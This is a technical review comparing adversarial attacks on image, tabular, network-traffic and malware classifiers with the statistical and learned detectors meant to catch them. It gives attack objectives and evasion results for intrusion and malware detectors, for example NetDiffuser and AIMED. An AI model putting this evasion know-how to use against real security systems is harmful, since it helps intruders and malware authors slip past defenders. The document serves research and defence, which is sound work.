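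A trained adversarial detector learns from labelled examples of known attacks, so it can pick up any regular trace an attack leaves, including in properties the attacker did not control. This is how Bechtle and colleagues' detector recognised most of the altered Higgs events. Even an unrealistic attack can get past a trained detector if it differs enough from the training examples.

None of these detectors receives the original input, so closeness to the original matters only indirectly. A small change keeps a photograph near other normal photographs, but it also keeps an intrusion near other intrusions, which may be what the detector flags.

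### Early detectors and informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker knew either nothing about the detector, its design but not its trained parameters, or everything. Even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had reported. On CIFAR-10, a fully informed attacker could evade each of the ten with images that people couldn't tell from the originals.

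One trained detector added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a classifier for the ten digits. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier using a formula that gives "adversarial" the highest score whenever the detector would flag the input. An ordinary attack that makes the combined network output a wrong digit therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector.

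Some detectors are also hard to evade at first. One method runs an image through the classifier about 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. When the attack used a single formula for both fooling the classifier and evading the detector, 60% of the attacks were still detected. Carlini and Wagner then optimised each image against several of these random networks together and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large, though still too small to see. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

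Another method uses the values in the classifier's last hidden layer to estimate how densely training images of the predicted class surround an image. It flags the image if this density is low. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density than its original 80% of the time, even though the attacker did not try to raise it. This counts against the idea that adversarial inputs naturally lie far from normal data.

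Some apparent differences between real and adversarial examples came from the dataset. Real MNIST digits have black borders, and ordinary attacks leave faint non-zero values there, which made one detector look effective. No such difference appeared on CIFAR-10. A Wasserstein attack that moves mass only a pixel or two should pass this check, because there is no mass close enough to the border to move onto it.

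### Maximum mean discrepancy

One of the ten detectors was a batch test that used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions. MMD needs a kernel, which is a function that gives the similarity of any two inputs. A common choice gives 1 for identical inputs and values close to 0 for distant ones. For a set A of normal inputs and a set B of new inputs, the squared discrepancy is:

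MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 · average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree apart from chance, and the result is about 0. MMD can detect changes that simpler checks miss. In the earlier example, feature Y always equalled X², and an attack redrew Y independently of X without changing either marginal distribution or the correlation. Let the similarity of two records be exp(−d²), where d is the straight-line distance between them. The average similarity is 0.398 within the original data, 0.360 within the altered data and 0.355 between the two, so MMD² is 0.048 instead of 0.

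A permutation test checks whether the MMD value is larger than chance would produce. The defender pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into two new sets, recomputes MMD, and repeats this many times. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the batch. Normal batches then cause false alarms about 5% of the time.

In 2017 the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test missed Carlini and Wagner's attacks, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced the failure to how earlier researchers had used MMD. Their Gaussian kernel compared raw pixels, which are a poor guide to what an image shows, and they hadn't tuned it to the task. The permutation test also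 assumes independent inputs, which an attacker can violate by, for example, making several adversarial images from one photograph.

Gao and colleagues' version, called SAMMD, compares images by the values in a classifier's last hidden layer. It tunes the kernel on part of the available data and uses a resampling method that allows for dependence in the data. SAMMD worked well against ordinary attacks. In later tests by another group, it flagged every batch of PGD examples once the batches reached 30 examples.

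### An attack on the statistics of every layer

That group was Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. Their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) alters a batch of images together and minimises two quantities at once:

γ · Σ_i MMD_i(normal images, altered images) + Σ_j loss(altered image j, its target class)

The second sum is small when the classifier assigns every altered image to the wrong class the attacker chose for it. The first adds up the MMD between the altered images and a guide set of normal images at each layer i of the classifier. The attacker picks normal images whose predicted classes match the target classes, because otherwise a batch meant to pass as horses would have to resemble a mixture of animals and vehicles. The attacker uses PGD to minimise the objective for 250 images at a time,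 changing no pixel by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The attack has to match the statistics of all the layers to avoid detection. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the last hidden layer, SAMMD's detection rate fell to 1% with 100 images, but tests on most of the earlier layers still flagged 80–100% of batches. When they matched all the layers, the detection rate was 3% or less at every layer, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier.

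The weight γ sets how much success the attacker gives up for stealth. At γ = 1, every image fooled the classifier, and SAMMD flagged 20% of batches of 300. At γ = 32, 97% of the images fooled the classifier, and SAMMD flagged 6% of batches. At γ = 128, SAMMD flagged almost no batches, but only 58% of the images fooled the classifier.

Kaya and colleagues repeated the main test with three network designs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Detection rates were mostly close to the false-alarm rate. SAMMD did best on one CIFAR-10 network, flagging 28% of batches of 300. A test that trained a new classifier to separate normal from altered images flagged at most 6% of batches, no better than the MMD tests, so the attack hadn't merely exploited a weakness specific to MMD.

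They also tested the same images on four published single-input detectors, which SIA wasn't designed to evade. The table shows the percentage of normal images each detector would have to flag to catch 95% of the adversarial ones, compared with 95% for random guessing.

| Detector | What it checks | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Density in the last hidden layer | 40 | 95 |
| I-Defender | Fit to a model of each class | 34 | 92 |
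| The odds are odd | Stability of the scores under noise | 56 | 88 |
| JTLA | Nearest neighbours at every layer | 83 | 90 |

SIA brought all four detectors close to chance, but they weren't of much practical use against PGD either, because the best would have flagged a third of all normal images.

The attack also defeated detectors with other purposes. One system flagged every batch when photographs of Boeing 747s replaced those of Boeing 737s, but it flagged none after SIA altered the 747s. Another detector looks for images from outside the training classes. Before the attack, it flagged 19% of normal images when set to catch 95% of the outside images. After the attack, it flagged 95% of normal images at the same catch rate.

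SAMMD recovered only with far more data. With 2,000 adversarial images, half for tuning the kernel and half for the test, it flagged 78% of batches. The best test on a single layer flagged 27% with 1,000 images. Kaya and colleagues conclude that detectors need more than 1,000 adversarial examples to perform acceptably, and they doubt that a real defender would have that many.

The tests made detection easier in one respect, because every batch was either entirely normal or entirely adversarial. If only a fraction f of the batch is adversarial, MMD² is f² times its value for an entirely adversarial batch. With one adversarial image in ten, it is a hundredth of that value.

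### Coherence and consistency in tabular data

Tabular detectors can check features directly, without using a classifier's internals. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) proposed two criteria for judging altered records. Coherence means that the values fit together as they do in normal records. The paper measured this by the share of successful adversarial records that an isolation forest or an autoencoder flagged. Consistency means that features contribute to the model's prediction as they do for normal records. The paper estimated each feature's contribution with a method called SHAP, and a record fails if any contribution lies outside the range seen in normal records.

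Both measures compare the altered record with normal records of the class the model predicted. If an attack makes a rejected loan applicant pass as an approved one, the record may be ordinary among all applicants but odd among approved ones. A separate detector for each class can catch such a record.

Itzhakev and colleagues compared two families of attack on four types of tree-based model, using three datasets that described Twitter users labelled as hateful or not, intensive care patients, and video broadcasts. The ordinary attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, start from a record that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, querying the model as they go. The dependence-aware attacks train an imitation neural network and use its gradients. They change a few features at a time, together with a feature correlated with them, and a penalty keeps the altered record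 close to the original in the network's internal representation.

The table gives the percentage of adversarial records flagged by the isolation forest. False-alarm rates were below 5% on every dataset.

| Attack | Twitter users | Intensive care | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100 | 95–97 | up to about 25 |
| HopSkipJump | up to about 50 | 20–30 | slightly lower |
| Dependence-aware, random features | 14–29 | 50–65 | near 0 |
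| Dependence-aware, important features | up to about 20 | below 30 | near 0 |

The autoencoder usually caught fewer. On the Twitter data, it flagged half of the boundary attack's records, all of them in one class.

The dependence-aware attacks were generally harder to detect, but they didn't necessarily get more records through. On the intensive-care data, the boundary attack fooled the models almost every time, but the isolation forest caught so many of its records that only 3–5% of attempts both fooled the models and escaped detection. The dependence-aware attacks on important features fooled the models in 16–49% of attempts, so at most 49% could get through even with no detection. HopSkipJump got more through than either, about 70–80%, but it needed around 120,000 queries per record, while the dependence-aware attacks queried the real model only once. A defender who limits queries could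 stop HopSkipJump without an anomaly detector.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of preserving dependence. On the Twitter data, the dependence-aware attacks changed about 7 features and the ordinary ones about 103, which alone could explain much of the difference. On the intensive care data, Itzhakev and colleagues added a step that uses regression models to predict four dependent features from the rest of the record, such as a diagnosis code that feeds into a severity score. But both kinds of attack could use this step, and no test left it out.

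The coherence and consistency checks often gave different results. For one dependence-aware attack on the video data, the isolation forest and autoencoder caught almost nothing, while the SHAP check flagged 90% of the records. For the boundary attack on one Twitter model, the isolation forest caught everything and the SHAP check only 26%. A defender would therefore benefit from using both kinds of check.

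Using a separate SHAP range for each class usually caught more adversarial examples than using a single range for all records. For HopSkipJump on one video model, detection rose from 0% to 87.6%. Some of this gain may come with extra false alarms, because the range for one class can't be wider than the range for all classes. Itzhakev and colleagues didn't adjust the two versions to the same false-alarm rate, so the comparison favours the narrower ranges.

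### NetDiffuser

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) attacks neural networks that classify network flows, and uses correlations to decide which features to change. It converts the correlation r between each pair of features into a distance, √(2 · (1 − r)), and groups features that are close together. The attack changes only the features outside any group, which the paper considers relatively independent. For example, the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the gaps between packets would form a group, while the shortest packet length may fall outside. This left 16 of 39 features open to change in UNSW-NB15, 30 of 77 in CICIDS2017 and 27 of 78 in CICDDoS2019, all public datasets.

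The distance formula is flawed because it can lead the grouping to treat tightly linked features as independent. It places features with a correlation of 1 at distance 0 and unrelated features at distance 1.41. Features with a correlation of −1 are at distance 2, the furthest possible, although each determines the other completely.

NetDiffuser then makes the changes with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic data in many small steps. The attack adds noise to a real flow, and the model removes it step by step. After each step, an ordinary attack such as PGD changes the chosen features to make a classification error more likely, and the next step moves the flow back towards typical traffic. The resulting flow is more typical, but nothing forces it to satisfy record constraints.

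Kumar and colleagues tested two detectors. Artifact trains a simple classifier on the scores from the density and random-network checks that Carlini and Wagner had evaded in 2017. MANDA flags a flow if the target classifier's prediction disagrees with the labels of similar traffic or if the flow lies close to the boundary between classes. The table shows each detector's AUROC (0.5 is guessing) against PGD and against the PGD version of NetDiffuser. The target classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer.

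| Dataset | Artifact, PGD | Artifact, NetDiffuser | MANDA, PGD | MANDA, NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

NetDiffuser made Artifact almost useless on two of the datasets but weakened MANDA much less. The paper's abstract gives 0.267 as the smallest drop in AUROC, but in the detailed results it is the largest drop for MANDA. In one case, MANDA did slightly better against NetDiffuser than against the ordinary attack. The abstract's 0.534 drop for Artifact comes from comparing NetDiffuser built on one attack with a different ordinary attack. When the underlying attack is the same, the largest drop is 0.523.

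On UNSW-NB15, NetDiffuser's flows resembled normal traffic more closely than PGD's. The Wasserstein distance between clean and altered data was 0.017 for NetDiffuser and 0.111 for PGD, and the squared MMD was 0.004 for NetDiffuser and 0.406 for PGD. But a smaller Wasserstein distance wasn't always necessary for evasion. Against a convolutional network on CICDDoS2019, NetDiffuser's distance was larger than PGD's (0.103 against 0.037), yet MANDA's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.951.

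PGD was also a weak baseline for realism, because it could change each feature by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with a smaller limit, restricted to the same independent features, might have evaded the detectors better. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much the grouping or the diffusion model contributed.

The tradeoff was a weaker attack on the classifier itself. On UNSW-NB15, PGD cut the one-layer network's accuracy from 89.1% to 16.4%, while NetDiffuser cut it only to 67.5%. Kumar and colleagues argue that the smaller drop is an advantage because operators are less likely to notice it. They calculate success after MANDA has filtered the traffic, when accuracy was 63.7% under PGD and 48.3% under NetDiffuser.

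The filter thus lowered accuracy against NetDiffuser, which suggests that it was discarding flows the classifier had got right. The largest reported gain in success, 29.93 percentage points, shows the same problem. In that test, NetDiffuser alone reduced accuracy only from 99.8% to 97.4%, and the filter then lowered it to 64.4%. A defender who noticed this could switch the filter off. These success rates therefore measure the combined effect of a mild attack and a poorly performing filter.

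### What a lower detection rate means in practice

Suppose 10 of 10,000 flows are adversarial and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags about 100 normal flows. The table shows what happens if a more realistic attack cuts the detection rate from 90% to 50%.

| Detection rate | Adversarial flows caught | Missed | Total alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 109 | 8% |
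| 50% | 5 | 5 | 105 | 5% |

The attacker gets five flows through instead of one. The analysts still have over a hundred alarms to check, nearly all of them false, so a drop of four wouldn't tell them that the attack had improved.

The false-alarm rate matters more to the defender than the attacker's realism does. If the defender could reduce the rate to 0.1%, the detector would flag only about 10 normal flows. A third of the alarms would then be real even at 50% detection, compared with 8% for the stronger detector with more false alarms. This is why Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

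An AUROC can be roughly converted to a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate if the detector's scores for clean and adversarial flows follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, MANDA's drop in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76 on UNSW-NB15 would mean that its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from about 35% to 9%. With 10 adversarial flows among 10,000 clean ones, it would catch three or four adversarial flows before the drop and one after, with about 100 false alarms in both cases.

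Batch tests have even more trouble with rare attacks. A batch of 1,000 flows would contain one adversarial flow on average, which reduces MMD² to a millionth of its value for a fully adversarial batch. The defender would have to watch two million flows to collect the 2,000 adversarial examples that SAMMD used against SIA, and would also have to identify which flows were adversarial. Batch tests make more sense when an attacker sends many altered inputs together.

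### How defenders and attackers can respond

A defender can look for structure that the attacker didn't preserve. SIA matches the values inside a classifier, but if someone used it on network flows, its objective wouldn't make the byte counts add up. Checking that arithmetic could catch flows that pass every statistical test. Similarly, Itzhakev and colleagues' SHAP check caught records whose values were unremarkable.

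*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to batch tests. In its experiments, a test based on MMD flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. MMD can in principle detect any difference between distributions, but in small samples it responds mainly to a shift in the average. USAD adds two comparisons, both using values from the classifier's last hidden layers.

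One comparison uses the spread of a set, which for the kernel used above is 1 minus the average similarity within the set. In the example with Y = X², the spread is 0.602 before the attack and 0.640 after. The other comparison adds random noise to each image and looks at how the classifier's internal values vary together in response. Adversarial images often lie close to a decision boundary, so noise tends to change the classifier's response to them more.

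USAD flagged nearly every adversarial batch, even with only ten images and an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Zhou, Tian and colleagues also tested batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial, which is still far more than the 0.1% in the network example, and USAD did better than earlier tests. They acknowledge that USAD can also flag harmless changes in the data, such as those a new camera might cause.

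Retraining is the other obvious defence. If Artifact had been trained only on ordinary attacks, training it on NetDiffuser's flows might restore much of its accuracy. But retraining needs labelled examples of the new attack, and the attacker can then change the attack again. The eleven-class network had already been trained on the type of attack that later defeated it.

The attacker's answer is to add the detector to the objective:

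minimise: classifier's loss on the wrong class + λ · detector's alarm score

The constant λ plays the same role as γ in SIA. This works most easily when the detector has gradients. An isolation forest has none, so the attacker would need to query it or train an imitation. Each extra check also leaves fewer inputs that pass them all, and stealth reduced SIA's success from 100% to 58%. Zhou, Tian and colleagues report that USAD withstood an attack designed to evade it. Gao and colleagues had said the same of SAMMD before SIA defeated it, so the USAD result needs independent testing.

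The studies made different assumptions about what each side knew, which makes their detection rates hard to compare.

| Study | What the attacker knew about the classifier | What the attacker knew about the detector | What the detector learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Everything in most tests | Nothing, its design, or everything | Normal images, and often adversarial ones |
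| Kaya and colleagues | Everything, or only a similar network | Its general approach | Normal images, and adversarial ones for SAMMD |
| Itzhakev and colleagues | Its answers to queries, plus similar data | Nothing | Normal records of each class |
| Kumar and colleagues | Everything | Nothing | Labelled traffic, and adversarial examples for Artifact |

The attacks in the last two studies evaded detectors they hadn't targeted, so an attacker who knew about the detectors could probably do better. But Kumar and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier, which few intruders would have.

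Access to the classifier can matter as much as knowledge of the detector. When Kaya and colleagues built SIA images on one network and used them against another of the same design, the attack succeeded 46% of the time instead of 97%. The best single-layer test flagged 84% of batches of 100 images, compared with 3% when the attacker had the target network. SIA was still harder to detect than PGD, which the same kind of test caught every time with only 50 images. But most of SIA's advantage depended on matching the internal values of the defender's exact network, which a defender can keep private.

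## Comparing realism and cost across attacks

Detection rates are hard to compare across studies, but researchers can also score realism without a detector. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, use four such measures. Proximity is the L2 distance between the original record and the altered one. Sparsity is the number of features that changed. Sensitivity divides each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so a change to a feature that rarely varies counts for more. None of these three accounts for dependence between features. Deviation, the remaining measure, does so with the Mahalanobis distance:

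MD(x) = √( (x − μ) · V⁻¹ · (x − μ)ᵀ )

Here μ is the average record and V is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, a record that lies a above the average in one feature and b above it in the other has:

MD² = (a² − 2 · r · a · b + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose people's height and arm span have a correlation of 0.9. One person is a standard deviation above average in both, and another is a standard deviation above average in height but a standard deviation below it in arm span. Both are 1.41 standard deviations from the average in ordinary distance. The first person's Mahalanobis distance is 1.03, while the second's is 4.47 because their proportions are very unusual.

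To turn the distance into a yes-or-no test, researchers usually assume the features follow bell curves. The squared distance then follows a chi-squared distribution, and 95% of normal records fall below a cut-off that depends only on the number of features. With two features, the cut-off for the distance is √5.99, or about 2.45, so the test accepts the first person and flags the second. The outlier rate is the share of altered records that the test flags.

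Like the correlation matrix, the test misses nonlinear dependence. It also works poorly on categorical features. If one record in 1,000 belongs to a category, that category's column has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a real record with a 1 there lies 32 standard deviations from the average. The test would flag that record even with 105 columns, where the cut-off is about 11.4.

### TabAttackBench

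He et al. ran five white-box attacks on four models and 11 public datasets. The datasets have between 569 and a million records and between 5 and 105 columns after encoding. Three mix numbers with categories, and the other eight contain only numbers. The models were logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers designed for tables.

FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM) limit the largest change to any feature. BIM is essentially PGD without a random starting point. The other two attacks seek a small L2 distance. DeepFool approximates the model as linear near the record, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats until the prediction changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the distance plus a penalty for failing to fool the model. The table gives outlier rates in per cent, with ranges over the four models.

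| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | about 100 | 14–34 | 20–46 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100 | 6–9 | 22–51 |
| Electricity (price changes) | 60–88 | 2–9 | 12–39 |
| house_16H (housing) | nearly 100 | 36–65 | 38–74 |
| jm1 (software defects) | 100 | 16–78 | 52–83 |

The attacks that minimise L2 distance look far more realistic, but Carlini and Wagner's attack sometimes achieved this by doing nothing. On jm1 it changed no features at all when the target was logistic regression. Even so, at least 16% of its records counted as outliers. So the test flags many real records on this dataset, and an outlier rate means little without the rate for clean records. (The paper prints the formula with the original record in place of the average, but that must be a slip, since an unchanged record would then have a distance of zero.)

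The attacks' budgets also differed. He and colleagues raised each attack's limit until its success rate levelled off, and they describe 0.3 of each feature's range as the standard setting for FGSM, BIM and PGD. But PGD's average L2 distance on Adult was 4.42 against the plain network, and changing 105 columns by at most 0.3 each can't produce a distance above 3.07. The paper's list of budgets for individual models gives 1 for this case, which lets every feature change by its full range, so an outlier rate of 100% is unsurprising. It would be fairer to compare the attacks' realism at the same success rate.

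Against the neural networks, FGSM and BIM left almost every category column unchanged, while PGD changed about half of them. PGD's random start is a likelier cause than its projection step, which He and colleagues say helps it search the categories. Half the time, a random move pushes a 0 below 0 or a 1 above 1, and clipping then restores the original value. The other half of the columns would be left with invalid fractions, which none of the benchmark's four measures checks for.

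To rank the attacks, He and colleagues combine the four measures into one score, where lower is better, and plot it against the success rate. They use random noise as the baseline. An attack counts as effective if its success rate is above the highest for noise, 65.9%, and as imperceptible if its score is below the lowest for noise, 0.181. Most of DeepFool's results are both effective and imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner's attack is imperceptible but often fails, while FGSM, BIM and PGD are effective but easy to notice.

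The paper combines the four measures with a harmonic mean so that a weakness on any one of them would show. But a harmonic mean stays close to its smallest input, and here smaller values are better, so the score can hide the weaknesses it was meant to expose. For example, an attack with 0.01 on one measure and 0.69 on the other three has a harmonic mean of only 0.04, even though 0.69 is the rescaled value of a 100% outlier rate. DeepFool's good ranking is easier to trust because its outlier rates and distances are also low when taken separately.

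BIM's success rate against one of the transformers fell as its budget grew, from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE. The drop was a sign of a poor search, as with the Wasserstein attacks on images. It disappeared when He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20.

### Changing a compressed code

An attack can also aim for typical records from the start. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, which has the same lead author as the benchmark, does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Like any autoencoder, a VAE compresses records into codes and uses a decoder to rebuild them. Its training also pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve, so that the decoder turns nearby codes into similar records. The VAE in this paper is also trained to produce codes that can be used to predict the record's class.

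The attack encodes a record as 8 or 16 numbers, adds a change δ to that code and decodes the result. For categories, the decoder picks the most probable option, so every category is valid. The attack adjusts δ in up to 300 gradient steps to minimise:

λ · max( score of the true class − highest other score, 0 ) + ‖δ‖²

The first term falls to zero once the model misclassifies the record, and the second keeps the change to the code small. In the main tests λ was 1, so the total could be lowest when the attack failed. For example, if the true class leads by 1 and changing the prediction requires a squared change of 4, the total is 4 if the attack fools the model and 1 if it leaves the record unchanged.

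The next table compares how this latent attack and ordinary PGD perform against a plain neural network. All figures are percentages. "Both" is the paper's estimate of the share of records that fool the model without being outliers.

| Dataset | PGD, success | PGD, outliers | PGD, both | Latent, success | Latent, outliers | Latent, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
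| Phishing | 96.8 | 100 | 0 | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
| German credit | 89.5 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Electricity | 62.6 | 0 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
| Pen-written digits | 85.4 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 85.8 |
| Forest cover | 95.0 | 100 | 0 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 56.7 |

The latent attack does much better on three datasets, a little better on Electricity and digits taken together, and far worse on German credit.

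The "both" column multiplies the success rate by the share of records that aren't outliers, which assumes that the two are unrelated. This assumption hardly matters on Adult, where the true share is between 17.6% and 21.8% for PGD and between 34.5% and 51.0% for the latent attack, however much the two groups overlap.

The outlier test also favours the latent attack because it measures Mahalanobis distance between codes, and the attack keeps changes to the code small. The test does not measure any odd feature values that the decoder introduces. The printed formula also compares the distance with the chi-squared value instead of its square root, which raises the cut-off from 3.9 to 15.5 for a code of eight numbers. If the software does the same, the true outlier rates are higher than reported for every attack.

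The paper attributes the failure on German credit to poor reconstruction. That dataset has only 1,000 records, and the VAE reconstructed 74% of its category values correctly, compared with more than 95% on the other datasets with categories. At that rate, about three of a record's 11 categorical features would change before the attack altered anything. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee success. The VAE reconstructed Adult more accurately than the phishing data, yet the attack succeeded 51% of the time on Adult and 98% on phishing.

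The latent attack also gives little control over which features change. On Adult it altered 4.7 of the 12 features on average. A penalty on the total change to the record cut the success rate from 51% to 29%, but the attack still altered 4.6 features. This seriously limits a real attacker, who may be unable to change some features.

### How far the results can be compared

Both studies use PGD and the Adult and Electricity datasets. On Electricity, PGD's outlier rate was 60–88% in the benchmark and 0% in the latent-space study. They used different budgets, scaled the features differently and measured outliers in different spaces. Since results can differ this much between studies with the same lead author, outlier rates from unrelated papers are unlikely to be comparable.

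The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found the same inconsistency across the field. The 53 studies it covered used 61 datasets, 32 of which appeared in only one study. Twelve studies used a single dataset. Only 18 of the 53 considered their attack's efficiency, and some of those reported running time while others counted queries to the model. Public code existed for 21 of the 61 attacks reviewed.

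The review also found that 38 studies enforced valid types and ranges, the most common kind of rule, and 33 held fixed the features an attacker couldn't change. Only 28 handled relationships between features, and 13 did all three. Of the 28, 19 enforced the relationships explicitly, for example with formulas or a solver, and 13 relied on a generative model to learn them (some did both).

Relying on a generative model is risky. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke known constraints. A VAE may well have the same weakness, and the latent-space study didn't check for it. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*, a doctoral thesis by Dyrmishi (2024), describes an extra layer that corrects model output that breaks constraints. The layer raised the success rate of attacks based on generative models without slowing them down.

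### Training on realistic and unrealistic examples

Realistic adversarial examples usually take longer to make than unrealistic ones, because the attacker has to solve constraints or run altered programs. A defender who wants thousands of examples for training needs to know whether unrealistic ones would work as well. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in three domains in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They hardened models by training them on either realistic or unrealistic adversarial examples, then attacked them with realistic ones.

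For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. The unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which introduces typos such as "pKorly". A spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's. For botnet traffic, the team compared FENCE with PGD. None of PGD's examples obeyed the known constraints. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters the program file itself and runs the result to check that it still works. The table gives adversarial accuracy as a percentage.

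| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
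| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Unrealistic examples gave full protection on botnet traffic, partial protection on text and almost none on malware. Generating up to four times as many didn't help with text or malware.

The time needed to generate realistic examples varied just as widely. TextFooler took 4.7 times as long per example as DeepWordBug, and FENCE took 7.9 times as long as PGD. AIMED took 45.3 seconds per example, 22,650 times as long as PGD. Generating the 1,500 malware examples used for hardening would therefore take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD.

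On botnet traffic, hardening with PGD worked better than hardening with FENCE and took less computation. On the Virut data, FENCE hardening lowered the classifier's AUROC on clean traffic from 0.80 to 0.72, while PGD hardening lowered it only to 0.79. The perfect scores still warrant some caution, because FENCE searches by gradient, and Simonetto and colleagues' genetic search succeeded on botnet data where their gradient attack had failed.

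Satisfying known constraints wasn't enough to make malware examples useful for hardening. The team also hardened the malware detector with examples from MoEvA2, a genetic attack. All of these examples satisfied the constraints the team had written down, but the hardened detector's accuracy against AIMED was 75.8%, slightly below the original detector's. MoEvA2 mostly changed byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed many features that record which system functions a program imports.

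Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the examples that take little compute resemble the realistic ones. They compared the directions of the two attacks' changes to the same input using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The similarity was 0.88–0.97 for botnet traffic, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE also both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443.

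Direction can't fully explain the results, since text scored about as high as botnet traffic but gained much less. The team also found that TextFooler's examples were spread more widely than DeepWordBug's, so typos left many weak spots untouched, which may matter more for text. On malware, AIMED's changes were about 2,000 times as large as PGD's, relative to the distance to the nearest harmless program. The malware test therefore can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of larger changes.

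The text attack may also be less realistic than labeled. Dyrmishi surveyed 378 people, found that they could notice the changes made by leading text attacks, and concluded that these attacks are impractical where a person checks the text.

Two newer malware studies are relevant to the same question, although neither repeats the experiment exactly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD, which makes small changes across the detector's whole input, with MalGuise, which changes the program file while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD. Training against PGD didn't consistently help against MalGuise, and raising PGD's training budget from 2/255 to 8/255 didn't reliably help. This agrees with the 2022 malware result and also shows that training on realistic examples may not protect against unrealistic attacks.

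*REPLICANT* (2026) suggests that variety also matters. It compared detectors trained on examples from an attack that learns a general strategy with detectors trained on examples from an attack that optimises each one separately. The learned strategy produced more varied examples along the way, and detectors trained on them coped better with an attack that wasn't used in training. This fits the text result, where more widely spread examples gave better protection.

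A defender can find out fairly quickly which case applies. At AIMED's speed, 100 realistic malware examples would take about 75 minutes to make. The defender could harden a copy of the detector with unrealistic examples, which are faster to make, and test it on those 100. If accuracy doesn't improve, the 2022 experiments suggest that more unrealistic examples won't help, and it may be worth spending the 19 hours needed to make a realistic training set.
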